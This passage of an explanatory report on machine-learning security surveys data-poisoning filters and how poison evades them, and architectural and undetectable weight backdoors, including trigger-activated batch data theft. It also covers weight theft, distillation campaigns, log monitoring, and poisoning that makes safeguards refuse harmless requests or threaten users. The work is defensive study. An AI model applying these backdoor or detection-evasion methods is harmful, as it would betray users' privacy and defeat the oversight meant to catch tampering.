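Asking the trained models simple questions about their favourite things worked better than filtering the data. A second model flagged something odd in every test of the poisoned models, compared with 30% of tests of a clean one. This method was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Nearly all of the training data in this attack came from the attacker, so the threat comes more from published datasets than from scattered comments.

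#### Outliers inside the model

Poisoned examples may look ordinary to a reader but have unusual representations inside the model. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a common defence called *spectral signatures* looks for directions in these representations along which a few examples lie far from the rest, and removes those examples.

This defence did poorly in the tests above. He and colleagues found that a version of it missed more than half the poison in every test. Clustering the representations worked well on some collections but missed at least 99% of the poison in 5 of 12 tests. Against *Phantom Transfer*, spectral signatures did no better than deleting a random tenth of the data.

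Attackers can also choose triggers that blend in with clean data. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that the representations of poisoned and clean examples largely overlapped when the trigger was a common word related to the attacker's chosen output. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most versions of three detectors for unusual text found no poison.

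Wu and colleagues tested a filter for poisoned data that removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn. It did badly because the poisoned examples were the easiest to learn. On two of the three tasks, almost every poisoned example had a lower difficulty score than almost every clean one, so removing the easiest examples instead might have caught nearly all the poison. An attacker who expected this reversed filter could try to make the poisoned examples harder to learn.

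Newer filters can do much better on some data. On 19 poisoned collections of pictures and text, *TraceGuard* (2026) always found at least 90% of the poison, while three older filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. But even 90% may not be enough if an attack needs a fixed number of documents. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poison and 250 documents must get through, the attacker has to supply

$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

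documents. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. The filter makes the attack more expensive, which may be enough to deter someone who has to buy domains, but posting more comments costs very little.

### Controlling where the data comes from

#### File hashes and delays

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the maker of an image list publishes a hash for every picture, people who download the pictures later can reject any that have changed. This stops the attack with expired domains if the maker calculated the hashes from the original pictures. It doesn't help if a picture was already poisoned when the maker collected it.

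Requiring pictures to match their original hashes also excludes harmless ones, because honest websites change their pictures too, for example by resizing them. Carlini and colleagues checked a list of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required a match would lose 62% of the available pictures. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to fool such a hash. After the researchers' warning, six collections began to publish exact hashes.

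For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Of the edits that editors eventually reverse, they undo about half within five minutes and about 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore remove most vandalism, but not false statements subtle enough for editors to miss.

#### Duplicate removal

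Developers remove duplicate pages to save computation, but this made no difference to the attack in the comment experiment. The filter compared whole pages, and a poisoned comment is a small part of a page that is otherwise unique. Comparing individual paragraphs would catch exact copies of a comment, but an attacker can use a language model to write thousands of different versions of one claim. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents.

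#### Provenance

Developers also need *provenance*, a record of where each item came from and when, because poisoned text may read like ordinary text. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. But a developer who gave less weight to every open page would lose many useful discussions, and an attacker can still buy an old domain with a good reputation or publish a helpful dataset under a new name.

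As with false feedback, the same records help a developer who has found one poisoned page to delete the rest of that attack's data. Deleting it protects the next model, but if the poison entered during pretraining, the developer may have to retrain the current model from scratch.

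## Attacks on training code, model files and weights

Many companies avoid the cost of pretraining by downloading a finished model. They have to trust whoever trained, converted or uploaded it. A malicious supplier can hide an attack in the code that comes with the model, in its structure or in its weights. If a company has a valuable model of its own, someone may also try to steal it.

### Downloaded models that run code

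Loading a model can run a program written by the model's author. This can happen in two ways, one of which involves the file format. Many weight files use *pickle*, a Python format that stores data along with instructions for rebuilding it. The computer follows these instructions when it loads the file, and attackers can add their own. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already used such files to steal login details and take remote control of computers.

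The other way involves separate code files. If a model has an unusual design that standard software can't build from a settings file, its author supplies Python files as well. When the user turns on a setting to trust this code, the software downloads the files and runs them with the same permissions as the user's other programs. Siddiq and colleagues counted the models that come with such code on five sharing sites, or *hubs*:

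| Hub | Share of models with the author's own code | Number with such code | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The total is about 46,000, though it probably includes duplicates, because OpenCSG copied thousands of models from other sites in 2024.

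Most of this code is probably harmless. The study scanned the 67,009 files that could run during loading and found many weaknesses an attacker could use, but no clear case of an attack. One scanner found weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face models with custom code, though over three quarters of its warnings about those models concerned a low-risk error-checking practice. Another scanner flagged 4.6% of the same group, mostly for more serious problems such as opening untrusted files unsafely. A malware scanner mainly flagged unusual file types.

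Safer file formats prevent code from running when a weights file is loaded, but they don't protect against malicious code in separate files. *Safetensors*, for example, stores numbers and a description of their layout instead of instructions to run. Siddiq and colleagues report that few developers have switched to safer formats, but they don't measure how many attacks these formats prevent.

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs that automatically scanned every upload. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand, which is practical for 16 models but not for 2 million. None of the hubs ran the authors' code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the user's other files. Some developers thought the trust setting only let the software read a description of the model, so warnings help less than they should.

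A company can build its own sandbox, read the code before running it, and load only that version from then on. An attacker who later hijacks the author's account can't alter that version. But the company also misses the author's bug fixes until someone has read the new code.

### Backdoors in a model's structure

A model file describes a series of calculations and the weights they use. An *architectural backdoor* changes the calculations. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built backdoors that let one request in a batch read or change the answer to another request.

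One attack adds a few operations to a language model's first layer. Some check the KV cache for a trigger at the start of a prompt, and if it is there, others copy data from one place in the batch to another. In one version, the attacker receives a copy of another user's answer, and the other user notices nothing. In a second version, the other user receives the answer to the attacker's prompt. Both versions work every time the trigger is present, because they only move data. Neither reveals what the other user asked.

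A third version steers the model's answer by shifting its internal representations. It can reveal a question by making the model repeat it before answering. On three small models, this worked for 88 to 100% of the test texts when the researchers changed the best layer, compared with 5 to 8% without the backdoor. On one model, changing the worst layer worked only 7% of the time, but an attacker can try all the layers before publishing the model. The same method could make a model refuse a harmless request or threaten to report the user.

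The attacker can't choose who shares the batch, so these backdoors are better suited to spying on strangers than on a particular person. Küchler and colleagues think code reviews may deter rogue employees at leading developers. They think the main risk is people who convert models to other formats or upload modified copies. Malicious software can also add backdoors. The paper cites earlier research in which a tampered compiler, the program that prepares a model to run on particular hardware, added one to a clean model.

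#### Proving that requests stay separate

The comparison tests described earlier would probably miss such a backdoor, because it does nothing until the trigger appears. Küchler and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks the calculations without needing to know the trigger. It gives each request in a batch a number. For every value inside the model, it then records the lowest and highest numbers of the requests that could have influenced that value. When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as

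$$(a, b) \star (c, d) = (\min(a, c),\ \max(b, d))$$

If the model adds two values from request 3, the result has the label (3, 3). Adding a value from request 7 changes the label to (3, 7). No later operation can change it back, because the first number never rises and the second never falls. The weights belong to no user and have a neutral label that leaves other labels unchanged. If every part of the answer to request 3 has the label (3, 3) at the end, no other request can have influenced the answer.

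The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 keep requests separate and found that 269 don't. It reached neither result for the other 1,050, as it needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation. Each model took less than 30 minutes.

The 269 leaks were accidental. To save memory, these models round values to 256 levels, whose spacing depends on the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If all the values lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If another user's request produces a value of 10, the spacing grows to about 0.043, so the model rounds everyone's values more coarsely. The researchers say this may be difficult to exploit.

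Each proof covers only one set of input sizes. A backdoor could stay inactive until a prompt has a different length, so a company has to check every size it uses. The proofs also hold only if the server and compiler work correctly. The program doesn't check for leaks through timing, and it can't check models that change their calculations as they run.

### Backdoors that inspection of the weights can't reveal

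A supplier can also hide a backdoor in the weights, either by poisoning the training data or by changing the training code. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves that, for one class of networks, a supplier can plant a backdoor that even a buyer with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect from the weights.

The theorem covers networks of the form $F(x) = g(Ax)$. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels. The first layer $A$ is an $m \times n$ table of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and training leaves it unchanged. It has to compress the input, so $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Training can change the remaining layers, $g$, as long as

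$$\alpha \lVert u - v \rVert \le \lVert g(u) - g(v) \rVert \le \beta \lVert u - v \rVert$$

for all $u$ and $v$, with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These layers therefore can't push two points together or pull them apart without limit.

The malicious trainer changes only how the training code draws the random numbers in $A$. The trainer first picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and then draws the rows of $A$ so that each one almost cancels out when multiplied by $z$. For an input of 784 pixels, the product of an honest row and such a list would typically be about 28 in size, but here it is close to zero. As a result,

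$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

and adding the secret pattern to any input hardly changes the network's output. The theorem makes three statements about this construction:

1. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks, including all their weights, is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. If a buyer receives one of the two at random and the distance is $d$, no test can identify it correctly with a probability above $(1 + d)/2$.
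2. For every input $x$, the outputs for $x$ and $x + z$ differ by at most about $\beta\sqrt{m}/2^{n/m}$.
3. Without $z$, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are closer than about $\alpha/(m^{\varepsilon}\sqrt{n})$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, even if it can read all the weights.

The first two statements need no unproven assumption. The third assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on related assumptions. All three statements describe what happens as $n$ grows, with $m$ growing as a power of $n$ but more slowly than $n$.

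A clean inspection of such a network's weights is therefore not evidence that the supplier was honest. Finding a suspicious pair of inputs wouldn't prove tampering either, because untampered networks of this kind also have such pairs. A buyer could block this particular backdoor, but not others, by choosing the random numbers for $A$ and checking that the delivered first layer matches them.

The result is much less informative about ordinary products. Training usually changes a chatbot's first layer, so the theorem usually doesn't apply to chatbots. The researchers demonstrated the backdoor on a network for pictures of clothing with $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, where $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57. Even without the hidden factors, that bound doesn't rule out a test that is right 79% of the time. They leave exact figures for real networks to future work.

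The backdoor is also limited, because the second input is always the first plus a fixed pattern. In a photograph, the pattern looks like noise, and a person would usually give both versions the same label. The backdoor could do more harm in data where every number matters, such as a financial record that a model compares with an earlier version.

### What a signature shows

A publisher can *sign* a model by computing a cryptographic hash of its files and using a secret key to create a signature for that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files haven't changed since the key's owner signed them. This catches a swapped file on a mirror site, or on a hub where someone has hijacked the publisher's account but doesn't have the secret key. The signature has to cover the code and the model's structure as well as the weights.

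A malicious publisher can put a valid signature on a backdoored model. A signature also doesn't protect weights already in memory, where someone may flip bits. Checking a signature takes little time, but the publisher has to guard the key and replace it if it leaks. Converting a model to another format changes its hash, so the original signature no longer applies. Küchler and colleagues consider conversion a major risk, so a careful company would do its own conversion from the signed original, which takes staff time and computing power.

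### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's rate limits, records or fees. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from its servers to 100 megabits per second, copying the larger model takes about 44 hours, which gives the company some time to notice. The limit would also slow the company's own transfers to another data centre.

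RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
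| 4 | Leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Outsiders can't place developers on this scale with much confidence, because developers publish few details of their security. Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in May 2025 that its strongest protections were meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That goal falls short of level 4 and, because it excludes sophisticated insiders, arguably of level 3. Anthropic may have improved its security since then.

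*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours in October 2026. The agents belonged to researchers at Cathedral, a security startup. The exposed data included meeting notes, pay details and staff messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach the weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it had detected some of the activity through monitoring before they reported it.

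A small team working for half a day has resources closer to level 1 or 2 than to level 3, so the result is a bad sign for the security of the systems the team entered. But a company can keep its weights on separate, better protected systems. The researchers didn't reach the weights, but that is weak evidence of such protection unless they tried. Internal messages could still help a later attacker impersonate an employee who has access to the weights.

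The most direct protection is to let fewer people and programs read the weights, but engineers who need to examine a fault or run an experiment then have to wait for permission. Companies can also try to make a stolen file useless. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from OPAQUE that restricts weights to approved machines. Its public demonstration used simulated evidence instead of real chips, so it is unclear how well the restriction works in practice.

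If a thief publishes a stolen model, the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues could help the owner prove where it came from. Only the trainer knows the secret pattern, so the owner could reveal it and show with two queries that the suspect model gives almost the same output for two very different inputs. This works only for the networks that the theorem covers.

### Copying a model through its answers

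A thief can also build an approximate copy without touching the file. The attacker sends many inputs $x$ to the original model $f$, collects the answers, and trains a new model $\hat f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(f(x), \hat f(x))\big]$$

where $D$ measures how much two answers differ. *Caliber* (2026) uses this formula for products that return a score for each possible answer.

Scores can reveal a simple model completely. Suppose the messaging company's filter adds up one weight per word and returns the exact spam probability $p$:

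$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j$$

The sum covers the words in the message. An empty message reveals the starting value $b$, and a one-word message reveals $b$ plus that word's weight. Anyone could copy a filter with 10,000 words by sending 10,001 messages. If the filter returned only "spam" or "legitimate", each answer would contain at most one bit of information, and copying the filter would take many more messages.

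Large language models are too complicated to recover this way, although *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that in 2024 researchers extracted part of the weights of production models. More often, the copier uses *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

#### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The developers wanted answers about coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would let Claude serve as a reward model. When Anthropic released a new model,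 MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so per-account limits do little to stop copying on this scale. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing.

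According to Just Security, OpenAI reported similar activity in February, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes copying as the core of those companies' development strategy.

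The evidence about who sent the requests seems stronger than the evidence about how much the requests helped DeepSeek. The advisory claims that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025, so they could not have helped to train the original R1, which was released in January 2025. Older models on the agencies' list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

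The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic sells the model in question and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) asks where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

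### Searching a copy for shortcuts

A stolen model can harm the original's users, because an attacker can search the copy for shortcuts in private. A search of 100,000 trials on a live product limited to 15 requests per minute would take more than four and a half days and leave 100,000 records. On the attacker's own machine, the same search might take minutes, and the company would see nothing until the attacker used the resulting trigger on the product.

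An attacker who has the weights also learns more from each trial, because they can calculate how small changes to every part of an input would affect the output instead of trying the changes one by one. Wallace and colleagues used this kind of calculation to find their universal triggers. A company that builds its product on a model with public weights gives attackers a close copy of the product, but it can run the same search before release.

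A copy trained on a model's answers is a less reliable guide to the original's mistakes. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes copies that are accurate from copies that match the original even on inputs designed to fool it. Suppose a filter gets 10 of 100 messages wrong, and the copy gets 10 different messages wrong. Both are 90% accurate, but the copy makes none of the original's mistakes. A copy can still be good enough for an attack, as in 2017, when researchers trained substitute models on the answers of image classifiers and used the substitutes to make inputs that also fooled the originals.

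### Limiting what the answers give away

A product can return a label without its probability, or an answer without the model's reasoning. This gives someone copying the model less to learn from, but, as with Jev, many honest customers need the probabilities, and programmers use the reasoning to find errors.

A company can also look for signs of copying in its traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look plausible, but the evidence builds up over many queries. Suppose each prompt in a series is 1.1 times as likely to come from a copier as from an ordinary customer. One prompt is almost no evidence of copying, but if the prompts are independent, 100 of them multiply the odds by nearly 14,000. A copier can avoid this by sending each prompt from a different account, so the company has to link the accounts first. *Caliber*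 argues that companies can't reliably tell copiers from legitimate heavy users, because their traffic overlaps.

The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. If the company wrongly suspects 0.1% of a million honest customers, a thousand people will unknowingly get altered answers. For them, the defence does the same harm as an integrity attack. Refusing the request or asking for proof of identity would at least let them object.

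It is also unclear how well such defences work against someone who expects them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) criticises tests that ignore copiers who choose their queries carefully, clean up the answers afterwards or use other features of the interface. A copier may also bypass the interface by buying other people's conversations with the model. Martindale describes this as especially hard to stop, because the developer sees only the original customers' ordinary requests.

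## Watching inputs and outputs after launch

Most attacks leave a trace in the product's logs because the attacker has to send the product something. An exception is when someone copies the product using conversations bought from other people. A single request or report usually looks ordinary, so the operator has to compare many of them to spot an attack.

### What to record

For every message, the messaging company could record the time, the sender's account and network address, the filter's version, its score and its decision. Other products need additional records:

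| Record | What it can help to find |
|---|---|
| Model version and release time | Behaviour that changed after retraining |
| Notes and documents the assistant retrieved | A planted note behind a strange answer |
| Server, cache use and time to first token | A customer who delays the others |
| Payment method and network address | Several accounts with one owner |
| Reports, complaints and staff labels | Wrong decisions |

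For each known shortcut, the company should track how often the feature appears and how often each output follows it, because an attack may change only one of these rates. In the earlier example of a filter that looks only at a footer, 41% of the collected messages had the footer. If all spammers add it, that share rises to 90%, but the output rate stays the same because the filter still accepts every message with the footer.

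An attack on honest mail changes the output rate instead. Suppose 200 messages a week name a certain shop, and the filter normally blocks 10 of them. Blocking 30 in one week would be about 6.5 standard deviations above normal. Among a million messages, those 20 extra blocks would change the overall rate by only 0.002 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

A sudden change can also be harmless, such as a rise in messages about parcels before Christmas. Staff can use the rates to choose which messages to read, then use counterfactual edits to test whether the feature caused the decisions.

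### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a product has a million sessions, of which 100 are abusive. A detector catches 99% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{\pi\, t}{\pi\, t + (1-\pi)\, f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are abusive, $t$ is the share of abusive sessions that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of honest sessions that it flags. Catching all 100 abusive sessions would hardly change the result. To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to reduce $f$ from 1% to about 0.01%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued for the same reason that false alarms are what limits systems that look for intruders.

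Test results can hide how many false alarms a detector will raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of programs that search agents' logs for signs of an attack. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test examples. The researchers also calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. With the same error rates, about 80% of its alarms would be real in a test where half the sessions contained attacks.

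A second check on flagged sessions can reduce false alarms. In the first example, a second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave 98 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because an honest user's unusual session may trigger both detectors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before responding to a signal, which leaves time for more evidence to arrive.

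### Accounts that act alike

Evidence from many accounts together can be much stronger than evidence from one session. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a program that Facebook and Instagram used to find such groups. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a page or network address, and happen within a set time, such as an hour. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the two accounts' actions over a week, their similarity is

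$$\frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

If two accounts each file 10 spam reports and 8 of them match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If only one matched, it would be 1/19, or 0.05. The program then joins similar accounts into groups.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the accounts and confirmed that over 99% were malicious. Facebook's other methods had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found in each part of the service. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap itself missed.

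Facebook achieved this precision partly by ignoring groups of fewer than 200 accounts, so it would have missed the merchant in the earlier example, who needs about 100. A smaller company could lower the limit, but it would then flag more honest groups, such as colleagues who share an office network. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) tested a different method on Facebook data, and 22 of the 671 groups it flagged, with 412 users in total, were legitimate.

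Attackers can also make their accounts look less alike. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added fictional campaigns written by a language model to real data from Telegram, a messaging service. A detector that looked for identical posts found every copied campaign, but when each channel reworded its posts, it did no better than chance. A detector based on timing failed when the posts were spread over six hours. A detector that compared the meaning of posts worked very well when each channel posted about the campaign four times a day. When each channel posted about it only once a day and made vague claims, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

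The false alarm rate in that test also varied by community. At a setting that caught 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels about alternative geopolitics and 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some groups were small, so these percentages are rough. News channels that repeat the same sources look coordinated even when they aren't, so an operator should measure false alarms separately for each community.

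On language-model services, the repeated element may be a task. In an example from Anthropic, hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of a request for expert data analysis.

### Labels that arrive late

Operators often can't tell at first how many of their alarms are real. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a system that flagged seven merchants, which analysts could review within minutes. The merchants were linked to 466 suspicious users, of whom only 81 (about 17%) were known fraudsters. The researchers then checked 20 of the other 385 accounts. All 20 had since lost access, and their case notes were consistent with payment fraud. The researchers estimated that at least 87% of the 466 were fraudulent, and that most of the fraudulent accounts had not been labeled yet.

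*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a card-fraud system in which 1% of the cards used for fraud were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its true label the "blind period", and says confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

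Some labels never arrive. For example, if the filter blocks an honest message, the recipient may never see it and so can't press "not spam". *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy estimates become biased when the model's own decisions determine which labels the operator sees. Staff can reduce this bias by labelling a random sample that includes blocked messages, but random sampling is a poor way to find rare attacks.

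### Fixed test inputs

Fixed test inputs give faster results because the operator already knows what the product should do with them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent language models the same input, asked for one token, and compared the probabilities over time. This method could detect a single step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) estimates that hourly checks with five prompts cost about $0.52 per year per service. One change detected in that study matched a provider's announcement that it had replaced one model with another.

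Tests on fixed inputs show that something has changed, but not whether the change did harm. They also can't detect someone exploiting an old shortcut, because the model stays the same. The operator therefore needs to run these tests and also track how often users take known shortcuts.

Fixed tests also have to run on the servers that customers use. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. An attack that affected under 1% of requests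 could be just as hard to notice as these accidental bugs.

### When blocking helps the attacker

If the operator in the first example blocked every flagged session, it would stop 99 abusive sessions and 9,999 honest ones. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if an abusive session does more harm than 101 wrongful blocks.

An attacker can also cause wrongful blocks on purpose. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) made Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests for unsafe content, reject over 97% of harmless requests. In another test, they made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% by poisoning its training data. These attacks required unusual access, either to the text that the victim's software adds to each request or to the model's training. But making a safety filter stricter after an attack may make this kind of attack easier.

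Automatic penalties for groups create a similar risk, because an attacker's accounts could imitate a rival's customers so that the detector groups them together. Facebook limited the harm from mistakes by giving large groups a CAPTCHA and cancelling only the actions that matched the rest of the group. This also protected people whose accounts had been hijacked. Attackers had used malware or tricked the owners to get about 64% of the accounts that installed malicious apps. Under this mild response, however, 5 to 15% of the detected accounts were caught a second time, some after passing the CAPTCHA.

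### Product design instead of a robust model

Because detectors miss attacks and block honest users, some companies try to train a *robust* model, one that an attacker can't easily fool. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need one. Robust training is expensive and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

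They compare an ordinary model, which every attack fools, with a robust one, which makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that robust training costs. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models do equally well when

$$z = A\,p$$

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, even if the training itself costs nothing. But the result depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If a successful attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

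$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

For $k = 10$, the robust model would be worthwhile even if its accuracy were only 86.3%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves borrowed money to where the lender can't recover it.

One recommended defense is to change the product around the model. A company can require a credit card to sign up, add simple rules that the model can't overrule, audit random decisions, and retrain regularly so that attacks stop working. In one example, criminals fooled a face-recognition system at a Chinese tax office and stole $77 million. Registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have made this much harder without any improvement to the model.

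The payments company Stripe provides some evidence for this approach. Criminals make small payments to find out which stolen cards still work, and Stripe's new limits on request rates blocked nearly 40 million of these attempts within a year. A model that considers the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant also raised the detection rate from 59% to 97%, according to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands. Neither figure measures how many honest payments Stripe blocked.

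The main objection to relying on product design is that it leaves the model's fault in place. Retraining on similar data can teach the model the same shortcut again, and honest users can trigger it by accident. One of Raff and colleagues' own examples supports this. A third party found that malware could get past the antivirus product Cylance if it contained text that the product associated with safe programs, and reported the weakness to the company. Restricting access would not have worked, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. Raff and colleagues say that a robust model was one of the only workable remedies. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close off easier methods of attack.

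Some of their risk estimates now look too low. They call poisoning by outsiders unrealistic and doubt that stealing a model is worth the effort. The later experiments with 250 poisoned documents and the copying campaigns reported in 2026 weaken both claims. Product design is still the better first defence when an attack would do little harm, because it is cheap and quick to change. When a single successful attack could do great harm, the company also needs to repair the model.

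### Privacy limits on logs

More detailed logs make attacks easier to find but expose more of users' private conversations. When Anthropic investigated the 2025 bugs, its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially ones that users hadn't reported.

*LeakSealer* (2025) groups logged requests and answers by similarity, so that analysts read only the outliers and representative examples from each group. Another option is to have a language model summarise each group. These summaries may not be anonymous, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from them. It reproduces a typical instruction to the model, which is to write specific descriptions and avoid vague ones. Specific descriptions are also more likely to identify someone.

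Deleting logs early protects users, but some labels arrive after the logs are gone. If the company deletes everything after 30 days and learns of a fraud after six months, it can't find out which feature misled the model. It could delete the text after 30 days and keep the score, model version and a list of known features for longer, but it would still lose the evidence of any shortcut that wasn't on the list.

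### Responding to an attack

The operator should limit the harm even before it understands the cause. If the filter suddenly blocks a shop's messages, the operator can send them to the "unsure" folder, slow down the suspicious accounts and pause retraining. It should also save the relevant logs before they expire.

The next step is to roll back recent changes. In 2025, Anthropic withdrew a change from one Claude model even though its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on that model. Rolling back is harder when several changes overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes in March and April 2026 that together looked like one general decline. The company had tested one of them, an instruction to write shorter answers, for weeks without finding a problem. It then removed instructions one line at a time and used a broader set of tests,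 one of which showed a 3% drop. A rollback can't fix a shortcut that the model has had since its first release.

The company can then fix the cause, for example by removing false labels, deleting a planted note and its copies, or retraining on balanced data. A fix can expose another fault. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs appeared after engineers fixed a rounding problem and removed an older workaround that had been hiding a deeper error.

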